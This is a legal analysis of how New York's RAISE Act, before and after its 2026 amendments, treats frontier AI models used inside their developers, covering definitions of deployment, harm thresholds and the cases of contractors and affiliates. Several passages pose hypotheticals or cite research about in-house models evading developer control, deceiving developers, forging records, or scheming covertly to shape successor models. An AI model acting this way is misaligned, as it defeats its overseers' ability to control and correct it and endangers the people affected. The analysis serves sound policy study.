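# Internal use of AI models under New York's RAISE Act, before and after the amendments agreed in 2025

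## The RAISE Act, its two texts and models used in-house

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the largest AI models. It regulates companies that train "frontier models", roughly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The biggest of these companies must write and publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

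A company that has trained such a model can use it well before any customer sees it. Staff test it, write software with it and, increasingly, use it for research on the next model. This is internal use, and some models are never used any other way. Even before release, somebody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs), an employee can misuse the model, or the model can act against instructions while it has access to the company's own systems. A safety law whose duties begin only when a model goes on sale would not cover these risks during internal use.

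New York has enacted two texts that treat internal use differently. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 (the original text) counted a developer's own use of a model as a form of deployment, so duties due before deployment could apply to a model that no outsider ever used. The replacement that Hochul signed in March 2026 (the amended text) counts only making a model available to a third party as deployment. It covers internal use through separate duties, which come from SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025. Neither text defines internal use, and the phrase doesn't appear in the original text.

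The two texts are easy to confuse because both are Article 44-B of the General Business Law and have the same short title. The same section number can also cover different subjects. Section 1422, for example, sets the penalties in the original text and the reporting duties in the amended one. Commentary from around the signing often blends the two. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, combines the original text's $100 million spending threshold with the amended text's much lower penalties. It also lists an annual independent audit, which is in neither text. The audit clause comes from print A of the bill, an earlier draft on the New York State Senate website, and was removed before the legislature voted on print B.

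### From bill to chapter amendment

The Senate version, S6953, dates from 27 March 2025, according to BillTrack50's legislative tracking page, *NY S06953*. Another tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)*, starts its timeline on 5 March, probably the date of the Assembly version. Both houses passed the bill on 12 June. It reached the governor only in December, almost six months later, and she signed it after vigorous negotiations, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*.

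Hochul opened those negotiations by proposing California's SB 53, nearly word for word. City & State (2025), which covers New York politics, described the result as a rewrite based on the California law, with a handful of changes to strengthen it. The deal took the form of a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first. The name comes from New York's practice of making each bill that becomes law a numbered chapter of that year's laws. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), an explainer from the New York watchdog group Reinvent Albany, says the legislature agrees to pass the second bill in exchange for the governor signing the first instead of vetoing it. Some chapter amendments fix technical errors, while others change the original bill's purpose.

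Under such a deal, the governor signs the first bill unchanged. The agreed changes become law only once both houses have passed a second bill and the governor has signed that too. So on 19 December 2025 Hochul signed the original text, including its broad definition of deployment, even though everyone involved expected to replace it.

The governor explained her decision in Approval Memo 76, which accompanied her signature. She objected that the original wording placed wide-ranging duties on developers of large models "without adequate specificity". According to the memo, the legislature had agreed to add published safety frameworks with standardized criteria, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office to receive the reports. She also wrote that when an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits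 of what the developer knew.

The passages DWT reproduced from the memo don't mention internal use or the meaning of "deploy". That is odd, given how much the change in that definition matters for models kept in-house. The narrower definition probably came with the rest of the California template, so nobody had to argue for it separately. The memo also isn't a reliable guide to the final wording. For example, its point about models that third parties have modified has no counterpart in the reporting section of the amended text.

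According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026. It had two identical versions, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* reports that the Assembly passed S8828 on 11 March, and that the governor received it on 20 March and signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. The parties agreed on these "2025 amendments" in 2025, but they did not become law until 2026. Section 2 of the New York State Senate's copy of A9449 repeals the whole of the original Article 44-B and replaces it with a new article.

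### Whether the original text was ever in force

It probably was, for eight days.

The last clause of the bill as passed, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set the start date at the ninetieth day after the bill became law. The ninetieth day after 19 December 2025 was 19 March 2026. The chapter amendment was supposed to move the start date, but on 19 March it had passed both houses and not yet reached the governor. It became law on 27 March, after that date had passed.

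Its clauses on timing work as follows:

- Section 3 strikes the words about the ninetieth day from the 2025 act and substitutes 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's print of S8828 shows the old words in brackets with the new date after them.
- Section 5 makes section 3 effective immediately, which means on signature.
- Section 5 also ties the repeal of the old article and the arrival of the new one to the date on which the 2025 act takes effect. After the change in section 3, that date is 1 January 2027.

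Nothing in section 5 backdates the change. On a plain reading, then, the original text took effect on 19 March, stopped on 27 March when its start date moved into the future, and will never apply again, because the repeal arrives on the same day as the new start date. From 27 March to the end of 2026 neither text binds anyone in New York. (SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026.)

One could argue that by resetting the law's start date, the legislature meant that the law had never started, so it was not in force during the eight days. The lawmakers may well have wanted that. But they wrote "immediately" in a bill they passed eight days before the old start date, when a prompt signature would have avoided the problem.

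Publishers of the code seem to have followed the plain reading at each stage. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), a commercial copy of one section of the original text, notes an effective date of 19 March 2026. The official version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), in a revision of 3 April, gives 1 January 2027. Lawyers had disagreed earlier. Alston & Bird told clients that the Act would take effect on 19 March, and Berman and Oberfield expected it to take effect in the spring. An analysis in the National Law Review distinguished the statute "as literally enacted" from the promised amendments and covered only the amendments, on the ground that they would govern once the law took effect in 2027. This was sensible advice for a company planning its compliance work, but it leaves out the gap in March.

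A second entry from Digital Policy Alert is harder to defend. It lists the law as entering into force on 19 March "with grace period", but the duties it describes are those of the amended text, which weren't law on that date. They could have been only if the 2025 act had already taken effect, so that the new article, which starts on "the same date", also started on 19 March. But then section 3, which moves the date to 2027, would have no effect.

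All of this is interpretation of the clauses, not a court's holding. On this reading, New York law briefly treated a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment. Neither text addresses violations committed during those eight days, and the practical stakes look small because the period was so short.

### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in each text depend on its definition of a very bad outcome, termed "critical harm" in the original text and "catastrophic risk" in the amended one. A developer's safety plan has to address that outcome, and whether the developer has to report an incident depends largely on the incident's connection to it.

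| | Critical harm (original text) | Catastrophic risk (amended text) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it is | A harm | A foreseeable and material risk of a harm |
| People | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property; a fall in the value of equity doesn't count |
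| Developer's conduct | "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model | "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model |
| Link to the harm | The conduct causes or materially enables it | The conduct will materially contribute to it |
| Number of incidents | No limit | The harm must arise from a single incident |
| Weapons route | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
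| Autonomous conduct route | Any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one, with no meaningful human intervention | A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Loss of control route | None | The model evades the control of its developer or user |

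Both definitions include the word "use", and both also cover storage. A disaster that begins with a model running inside the company can therefore count under either text, as can one that begins with stolen weights. This matters most for the amended text, which no longer treats internal use as deployment but still includes it in the definition of catastrophic risk.

The amended text adds "development" to the definition of critical harm, restoring something close to an earlier version. Print A of the bill, in the New York State Senate's copy, included harm from a developer's "creation" of a frontier model, but Print B, the one that passed, dropped the word. Adding "development" removes a doubt about whether the definition covers harm from models still in training. Suppose a model gets access to outside tools during a training run and causes damage through them. Under the original text, a lawyer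 would have to argue that training a model is one way of using it. The lawyer could point out that the exception for training is in the definition of "deploy" and not in the definition of critical harm, but a developer would contest the argument.

Of the additions, the loss of control route bears most directly on in-house models. Suppose a model used only by its developer evades the developer's control and, through an error for which no human would face prosecution, brings down part of a power grid, killing 200 people. The death toll is high enough for critical harm, but the event fits neither of the original text's two routes, because no weapon was involved and the model's conduct wouldn't have been a crime of the required kind if a person had done it. Under the amended text, a foreseeable and material risk of the same event is a catastrophic risk, because the harm would arise from the model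 evading control.

Evading control counts only if the risk is one of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The amended text adds no further condition. Wiley's summary is wrong on this point, because it attaches the words "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" to the loss of control route. In the New York State Senate's copy of A9449, those words belong instead to the definition of a critical safety incident, where they qualify a model's use of deception against its developer. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the clause correctly.

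The original text addressed loss of control to some extent. A developer's safety plan had to describe tests of whether a model could evade control in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm, and an escape of model weights could be a reportable incident. Under that text, however, loss of control could lead to critical harm only through a weapon or a crime.

In other respects the amended definition is narrower. Suppose an unsupervised in-house agent forges business records in thousands of small transactions until the losses pass a billion dollars. The original text covered any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and damage could be added up across incidents. The amended text lists only a few crimes, not including forgery, and requires all the damage to come from one incident. The risk of such a scheme would fall outside the amended definition unless a prosecutor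 could recast the scheme as a single theft or a cyberattack, or show that the model had evaded control.

The two texts also treat misuse by an employee differently. If a researcher at the company used an unreleased model to help make a biological weapon, the original text would attribute the harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the researcher's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of those activities, and a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The amended text drops this test, so the developer could no longer argue that it had no reasonable way to stop the researcher. Instead, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's conduct would have to contribute materially to the harm. The amended text also excludes risks from information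 that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data), so the developer could argue that the researcher might have found the same instructions in a library.

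## How the original text counted a developer's own use as deployment

Under the original text, a large developer had to publish a safety plan and put safeguards in place before "deploying" a frontier model, and could not deploy one if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Whether these duties applied to a model the developer used only internally depended on the definition of "deploy" in section 1420(5).

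In the New York State Senate's copy of the bill as passed, that sentence has a clause on use, a clause on access and three exceptions:

- To deploy means "to use a frontier model".
- It also means to make one "foreseeably available to one or more third parties", so that they can use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software.
- The exceptions are for "training or developing the frontier model", for "evaluating the frontier model or other frontier models", and for complying with federal or state laws.

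### The developer as user

The use clause has no subject, but section 1421 places the duties on the large developer of the model, so the relevant use is the developer's own. Courts generally avoid readings that make words redundant. Reading "use" as use by customers would do that to this clause, because the access clause already covers outsiders and lists "use" first among the things they might do with the model.

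Other parts of the bill support this reading. The bill's title and the heading of section 1421 both refer to the "training and use" of frontier models. The definition of critical harm lists release separately from use, so the drafters used the word "release" when they meant it. The definition also separates use from storage, which suggests that a trained model sitting idle on the company's servers would not count as deployed.

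The word "operating" in section 1424 is mild evidence against counting a developer's own use as deployment. The section limits the Act to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, and "operating" would be redundant if deploying included every kind of use. But the definition of "deploy" has exceptions, so "operating" still covers models that are not deployed, such as those that run only in safety tests.

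Outside the exceptions, the use clause also covers any use of a model, no matter how many people use it, for how long or for what purpose. Read literally, it means that an engineer who asks an unreleased model to fix one bug in the company's payroll software has deployed the model. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue over that, but the developer would have been relying on the attorney general's restraint rather than on the text.

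### Whether the exceptions apply to in-house use

The exceptions come at the end of the sentence, right after the access clause. Courts sometimes apply a trailing qualifier only to the phrase nearest to it. If they did so here, the exceptions would cover a developer that gives outsiders access to its model for testing, but not one that tests the model itself. Every in-house run would then count as deployment, including the runs needed to train the model.

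A comma separates the exceptions from the text before them, which lawyers usually take as a sign that the exceptions apply to the whole sentence. Section 1421 provides a better argument. Before deploying a model, the developer had to record the results of the tests it used to assess that model. Getting those results requires running the model, so if a test run counted as deployment, the developer would have to record the results before it could get them. The drafters softened the duty with the words "as and when reasonably possible", which makes the contradiction less stark, but this would still be a strange way to read a safety law.

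The exceptions very probably apply to both the clause on use and the clause on access, because the one for legal compliance makes most sense for access, for example when a court orders a developer to let an outside expert examine a model.

### Using model A to build model B

Suppose a company finishes training model A, keeps it in-house and tells its researchers to use it to build a successor, model B. The researchers are plainly using a frontier model, but an exception may cover them.

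Suppose a company's researchers use one frontier model, A, to develop another, B. The definition of deployment has an exception for "training or developing the frontier model". Because the definition opens with "a frontier model", "the frontier model" most naturally refers to the model in use, A, rather than the one being developed, B. The exception for evaluation extends to "other frontier models". Read literally, the definition lets a company use A to test B without deploying A, but counts using A to build B as deployment.

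The main argument for this reading is that the drafters wrote "or other frontier models" for evaluation but not for development, a few words earlier in the same sentence. A court would normally presume that they intended the difference.

Other parts of the bill make an oversight less likely, because they show that the drafters had considered the use of one model to build another. The safety plan had to describe tests of whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. That clause treats building the new model as a use of the existing one, and it refers to the new one as "another" model. Similarly, the bill defines knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model to match a larger one, as a technique that "uses" the larger model or its output.

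The contrast also makes sense as policy, because testing a model tends to reduce risk, while using one model to help build the next is the in-house use that worries researchers most. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a company that unknowingly uses a "scheming" system for its research, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system could gather resources and influence the next models without anyone outside the company knowing it existed. An exception for building successors would have let a company use a model this way without first publishing a safety plan.

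MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that developers often use distillation to make cheaper versions of their flagship models. On the strict reading, a company that distils an unreleased model has deployed it, even if customers only ever see the smaller model. This holds even if the smaller model cost less than $5 million to make, which is too little for it to be a frontier model itself. The drafters may not have foreseen this result, but it is defensible, because otherwise a company could sell most of a dangerous model's abilities through a smaller model and say that it had never deployed the dangerous one.

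There are several arguments against the strict reading, and they differ a good deal in quality.

In "developing the frontier model", "the" refers to a particular model. "The frontier model" reappears in the evaluation exception next to "or other frontier models", where "other" makes sense only if a particular model is meant. If "the" were generic, as in "the electric car has changed the industry", "developing the frontier model" would mean developing frontier models in general and would cover B. But the reader would then have to switch meanings in the middle of the sentence.

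A more modest version of the argument is that B may still be A. The bill doesn't settle when further training turns one model into a different one. If the company starts from A's weights and keeps training, it can reasonably say it is still developing A. This argument would cover an upgrade but not a successor trained from scratch.

Another argument is based on the ordinary meaning of "deploy". Researchers who use an unreleased model as a tool wouldn't usually say they had deployed it, and courts sometimes let the everyday sense of a word limit a broad definition. But accepting this argument would remove the use clause altogether, along with the reading that counts using model A to build model B as a deployment. Specialists also vary in how they use the word. The International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues quote, lists "internal deployment for use by the system's developer"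 as one form of deployment.

Legislators had already used the word this way too. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found several that define "deploy" simply as "use". Colorado's AI Act, for example, defines it as using a high-risk AI system. They concluded that such definitions could cover a company's use of its own system, but stressed that this was only a possible interpretation. New York's bill, then a month old, isn't on the list of supporting laws and bills at the head of their chapter. It would have been a better example than most of those they chose, because it put "use" into a law that regulates only developers. Definitions like Colorado's can apply to any business that uses an AI system, so covering a developer's own use takes an extra step.

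Of the arguments against the strict reading, a court would take the burden on research most seriously. Companies that train frontier models use them for research every day. On the strict reading, the duties for model A fall due when A first helps with B, which could be months before any launch. The development exception would then cover only work on A itself, much less than it seems to cover. A judge who thought the legislature wanted to leave research alone could read "the frontier model" as whichever model the company is developing. The Act's civil penalties would help the company's case, since courts are often reluctant to penalize conduct that a law doesn't clearly cover. However, the strict reading would still allow the research unless using A would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the company would need a safety plan and safeguards earlier.

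The strict reading fits the words better, and a developer's lawyer would have been rash to advise ignoring it. But this question would seldom have decided a case, because a company that gives its researchers a powerful model rarely stops them from using it for other work. Once somebody uses A to draft product code or a budget, the use clause applies without any argument about B. The question matters for a model that the company restricts to research, and for the first days or weeks that any model is in use.

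*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that rules that assume a system is developed first and deployed afterwards are hard to apply to systems that do operational work and contribute to further development at the same time. The paper's comments on New York concern the amended text, but the original text's exceptions have the same weakness because they sort uses by purpose, and an in-house model often serves several purposes at once.

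### Seven cases

The table applies the definition of deployment to A, an unreleased frontier model, on the assumption that the exceptions cover both clauses. B is a successor to A that also meets the definition of a frontier model.

| What happens | Deployment of A? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff write product code with A | Yes | Use, and no exception fits |
| Researchers write B's training code with A | Probably | The development exception covers A, not B |
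| A generates training data for B | Probably | As above, and the bill's definition of distillation treats similar work as use |
| A grades B's safety tests | No | The evaluation exception extends to other frontier models |
| The developer runs A in A's own further training | No | The training exception covers A |
| An outside contractor tests A | No | Access, but for evaluation |
| A partner company gets access to A for its own work | Yes | Access by one third party is enough |

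In the first case, the developer could have argued that all staff use was evaluation or development, because staff who work with an unreleased model also discover its flaws, and the company can log their sessions and train the model further on the logs. The words "except for" don't require that development be the only purpose, or even the main one. But a company learns something from nearly everything its staff do with a model, so this reading would have left the use clause covering almost nothing. A court would probably have looked at the main purpose of the work, which here was to write code for a product, and counted it as deployment.

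The training code and the training data raise the same question, but the developer's position is a little weaker with the data. When researchers ask A for help with code, the developer can describe A as an ordinary office tool used during B's development. But when A writes the examples that B learns from, A's output becomes part of what trains B. That is close to distillation, which the bill already describes as using the larger model, though it isn't always distillation in the bill's sense because B may be the larger of the two. If the examples are used to train A itself instead, the training exception applies.

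Using A to grade another model's safety tests is exempt, with two limits. First, the exception covers only other *frontier* models, so read literally it excludes grading the tests of a small model that falls below the thresholds for computing and cost. This was surely an accident, as nobody had a reason to discourage the testing of small models. Second, the exception fits badly when A's grades are used to train B. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If A's grades serve as those scores, A is doing the same work as before, but the purpose is now to train B, so the case looks much like the one about training data.

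A's own further training is exempt however long it lasts. That training can include sessions in which A writes software, searches for information and operates other tools, all to produce experience for A to learn from. The exception doesn't limit the scale of the run or A's access to outside systems. So a company could run a model for months on tasks that look much like work without this counting as deployment.

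For the contractor and the partner, the purpose of the access matters more than who they are. A contractor who tests A is evaluating it, but no exception applies if the same contractor uses A to write software for the company. The bill doesn't define "third party", so a lawyer might argue about whether a contractor is one. The advantage of having both clauses is that the answer makes no difference, because the work of a contractor who isn't a third party is the company's own use. Giving a single partner company private access is enough to count as deployment, even without a public release. A partner that only tests A is in the same position as the testing contractor, but one that tests A during its ordinary business raises the problem of mixed purposes again.

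### Where the use clause came from

From the start, the bill defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making one available. The wording is the same in the New York State Senate's copies of the first Assembly print, A6453 of 5 March 2025, and the first Senate print. Both prints also distinguish developing "the frontier model" from evaluating "other frontier models".

The exceptions were narrower in the first print, covering only what was "reasonably necessary" for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. Print A removed that condition. The Assembly's version dates from 16 May, according to the legislative tracker Plural, and the Senate's from 3 June, according to a similar service, FastDemocracy. The change favoured developers, because a company that called its staff's everyday use "development" would no longer have had to show that the development reasonably required that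 use, only that the use was for development.

The drafters edited the definition of "deploy" in the spring of 2025 but left the use clause and the contrast unchanged. In the same print, they revised the clause about creating other models. The first print referred to "another foundation model". The New York State Senate's copy of print A changes this to "another frontier model" and adds the question of whether a model could evade its developer's control. The drafters were therefore thinking about what a model might do before release, and about one model building another, while they were editing the definition of "deploy". This is decent evidence that they kept the use clause on purpose, and weaker evidence that they intended its result when model A builds model B.

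The first print and print A both required a company to adopt a reduced safety plan before it began training a model that would make it a large developer. Print B dropped this rule, which left the use clause as the only provision that could make a safety plan due before an outsider got access to the model.

New York probably took its original, broad definition of "deploy" from California, as it did the narrow one that replaced it. MultiState reports that the RAISE Act was inspired by SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 also imposed duties before a developer used a covered model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. But its evaluation exception covered only the model in question, so New York seems to have added the reference to other frontier models. The contrast between New York's exceptions is therefore less likely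 to be a slip, since someone widened one and not the one beside it.

Alex Bores, the Assembly member who introduced the bill, wrote a memo to accompany its first print, but the memo does little to clarify whether internal use counts as deployment. As MultiState quotes it, the memo lists four things companies need to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The list doesn't mention internal use or the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, which MultiState added to the list itself.

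Bores discussed internal deployment that spring in *The RAISE Act*, a long interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, recorded while the bill was pending. One chapter, a little over two minutes long, is called "Internal Deployments and Their Risks". This makes it hard to argue that he hadn't thought of in-house models, though it doesn't prove what effect he expected the word "use" to have.

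### Who noticed in 2025

Hardly anyone seems to have noticed that the original text counted a developer's own use as deployment, judging by how people described the bill. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, a newsletter report from June, described a requirement that companies not "release" models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* (2025), from November, also described a prohibition on release. These are short summaries for general readers, and "release" is a natural simplification of "deploy", but it leaves out the models that a company keeps for itself.

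Even a supporter who read the bill closely missed that it counted a developer's own use as deployment. *RTFB: The RAISE Act*, a commentary Zvi Mowshowitz published shortly after the bill passed, goes through the definitions and duties one at a time. When it reaches the duties due before deployment, it explains deploying as "externally, as in giving a third party access". That is wrong for the bill he was discussing, though it almost exactly matches the amended definition, which didn't exist yet. Every print of the bill has the use clause, so the error can't have come from reading an old one, although some readers of the post had trouble finding the latest print on the Senate's website. Mowshowitz also worried that the bill was too weak, so he had no motive to read it narrowly. He probably didn't check the definition of "deploy" because the word was so familiar.

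None of the objections that Transformer reported specifically mentioned everyday research, although a rule that covered it would have given opponents a useful argument. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill rushed and said it would be an "eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. Jack Clark of Anthropic warned of a risk to smaller companies, and came closest to raising the issue when he called some of the bill's key definitions overly broad or unclear. He may have had "deploy" in mind, but the report doesn't identify the definitions.

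When the sponsors argued for the bill, they talked about releasing models. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who carried it in the Senate, compared it to rules against selling a car with no brakes, and asked why developers should be able to "release incredibly powerful AI tools" without safeguards, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Bores's opinion piece that autumn, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, summarised the ban as a duty to "not release models" that a company's own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous. He argued that competition leads one company to shorten its safety testing so it can launch first, and that its rivals then follow. This supports regulating launches more than it supports regulating models that a company never intends to sell, although the same rivalry could push a company to use a model in its own research too soon.

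A developer sued over in-house use would certainly have quoted these statements. They would have helped in the A-builds-B case, where the text is somewhat ambiguous, but much less in the product code case, where it is almost entirely clear. Courts also give little weight to what a sponsor writes in an opinion piece after both houses have voted.

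## How the amended text limits deployment to third parties

Section 1420(5) of the amended text, in the New York State Senate's copy of A9449, defines deploying as making a frontier model "available to a third party" so that the third party can use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software. A second sentence excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The definition no longer covers a company's own use of a model, whether one engineer asks an unreleased model to fix the payroll software or the whole research division runs on it for a year.

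A smaller change is that the amended definition drops the word "foreseeably". The original covered making a model "foreseeably available", so the attorney general could have argued that a developer with poor security had made its weights foreseeably available to thieves. That argument was already weak, and it has almost no chance without the adverb, because making something available normally means doing so on purpose.

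The exception for complying with federal or state laws has also gone. If a court orders a developer to let an expert examine a model, the exception for evaluation should still apply. But if an agency obtains a model under a legal order and puts it to work, the developer has probably deployed it. (The Act limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental bodies, but the definition of "deploy" refers to a "third party", which the Act leaves undefined.)

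Apart from the paragraph numbering, the wording is identical to the two sentences in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and Counsel Stack's copy of the California code matches. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, already has almost the same sentences, except that the bill then regulated "foundation models" in general. California's drafters therefore wrote the definition at least five months before New York agreed to adopt it. A New York judge could use California decisions to help interpret it, but they wouldn't be binding, and some of the surrounding terms differ between the two states.

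### Why internal use is no longer deployment

The rest of the amended text shows that giving an employee a login does not make the model available to a third party, even though an employee and a company are different persons in law.

A large frontier developer must describe in its written safety plan how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The reference to internal use would be redundant if internal use were deployment. The definition of catastrophic risk also lists "use" and "deployment" separately. The equivalent list in the original text paired "use" with "release", so use could still be read as a form of deployment.

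The transparency report that a developer must publish when it deploys a model is further evidence that deployment means making the model available to third parties. The report must give the model's release date, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. Customers need these facts, but a model that only the developer's staff use may never have a release date.

This public report is the main requirement a developer avoids by keeping a model in-house. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cooley, points out that the amended text drops the ban on deployments that create an unreasonable risk. Whether something counts as deployment therefore matters much less than under the original text.

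*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart by Gluck from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, correctly treats the two states' definitions as identical, but wrongly describes the transparency report as where developers publish risk assessments from internal use. A developer that never deploys a model does not have to publish a transparency report on it. The developer sends the summary of its internal-use assessments to the state in confidence.

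### Whether the scope is unclear

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, argues that unclear scope lets in-house systems escape laws on frontier AI. Some laws exempt research without defining where research ends. Others define deployment in a way that may leave out internal use, or let companies set their own thresholds. The amended text clearly has a narrow definition of deployment. The paper notes that a developer never has to publish a transparency report for a model that stays in-house.

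The main reply, which the paper itself makes, is that the amended text regulates internal use through separate duties. The paper describes the New York and California laws as the most explicit attempts to address internal use among those it examined. The safety plan has to cover risks from internal use, the state receives periodic summaries of those risks, and the state's incident reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) similarly contrasts SB 53, which expressly covers internal deployment, with the European Union's AI Act, which doesn't clearly do so.

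Kwon and Casper's remaining complaint about scope is that neither state defines "extensively". The word is vague, since it could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it or how much the company relies on the results. But Kwon and Casper overstate its importance when they call extensive internal use the threshold that "triggers regulatory obligations". The word appears only once in the amended text, in the item about reviewing assessments before a decision. The item on managing catastrophic risk from internal use has no such qualifier, and neither do the duties to send summaries and report incidents, so light use of a model doesn't exempt a developer from any of these.

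Legislators could also delete the word. The July draft of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), omits it. The draft keeps the third-party definition of "deploy" almost unchanged, but it requires the developer's plan to cover the decision "whether to internally utilize such model", even if the use would be light.

The paper cites print A of the original RAISE Act bill, in which "deploy" still included use, but the section numbers it gives come from the amended text.

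The paper is more persuasive on what should trigger a duty. It suggests looking at what a system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or does work the company relies on, but regulators would have to trust the company's own account. The paper's alternative is a mechanical threshold, such as a limit on the total computing a model uses while running, which is easier to check but may not track the risk. Third-party access is also easy to check, because contracts and account records show when it began, but a model can be dangerous long before that date.

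### Parent and sister companies

Suppose a developer lets a sister company's advertising business use an unreleased model. The Act's definition of "deploy" doesn't mention affiliates. The Act defines "affiliate" broadly enough to include parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, but it uses the word only to add up a group's revenue when deciding whether a developer is large.

This omission favours treating the sister company as a third party. The two companies are separate legal persons, and the "frontier developer" is the person who trained the model. When the drafters wanted to count the whole group, they wrote "together with its affiliates". They could have written "a third party other than an affiliate" here, a phrase common in commercial contracts.

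The best counterargument relies on the definition of "person", which New York kept from its original text and which includes a "group of persons acting in concert". If one company owns the chips, another employs the researchers and the parent directs the work, the group may itself be the person who trained the model. Its members would then not be third parties to one another. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" the same way, but its list of definitions does not include "person", so this argument would be harder to make there.

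Whether an affiliate counts as a third party should probably depend on what it did. A parent that directed the training would be part of the developer, while a sister company that only wants a coding tool would be a third party, and giving it access would be deployment. No court has considered this question. A corporate group could avoid it by moving the staff who use the model into the company that trained it.

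Another risk is that an affiliate's use will count as neither deployment nor internal use. A developer could treat a sister company as part of its group to avoid calling it a third party, but as a separate company to avoid calling its use internal. The Office, the state unit that administers the Act, could prevent this under section 1429, which lets it adopt rules to implement the Act.

### Contractors

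Under the amended text, a contractor's use of a model for ordinary work counts as deployment only if the contractor is a third party. The original text did not make this distinction.

Decent evidence suggests that a contractor can be a third party. The safety plan must describe how the developer uses "third parties" to assess catastrophic risks, and outside assessors normally work under a contract. The July 2025 version of California's bill was more explicit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it referred to assessments by a third party "that contracts with a large developer" and required the developer to disclose that party's "predeployment access".

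However, people who work on security tend to group contractors with employees. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats both as potential insider threats if they have privileged access. It would also be odd to count a model as deployed just because one engineer on a team using it was a freelancer.

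A court could reconcile these points by looking at whose work the contractor is doing and who controls the access. If a freelancer works on the developer's machines under its instructions, that would count as the developer's own use. A consulting firm with its own account, free to use the model for other clients, would be a third party. A firm that uses the model on its own systems, but only for the developer's project, could count as either, and a cautious developer would publish the transparency report.

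Some of these cases would be easier under the definition in the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in 2025. Kwon and Casper report that the bill defines deploying a model as releasing it or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Under that definition, letting a contractor use a model only on the developer's own servers would probably not count as deploying it.

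Storing a model on a cloud company's servers is very unlikely to count as deployment under New York's definition. Taken literally, the definition might apply, because the developer has given an outsider a copy of the weights. But the cloud company holds that copy for the developer and has no right of its own to use the model. The definition of catastrophic risk also lists storage separately from deployment.

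### Early access and the primary purpose

Anthropic's handling of its model Claude Mythos Preview illustrates where internal use ends. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026. In April Anthropic gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners, but it didn't plan a general commercial release because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

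New York's Act was not in force, but California's identical definition was. Under that definition, the model was in internal use for about six weeks, until the partners got access. If the main purpose of that access was to let the partners secure software, as the title of Anthropic's announcement suggests ("Securing critical software for the AI era"), it was deployment, even though the public never got the model. Under New York's original text, deployment would have begun once staff used the model for work outside the exceptions, perhaps as early as February.

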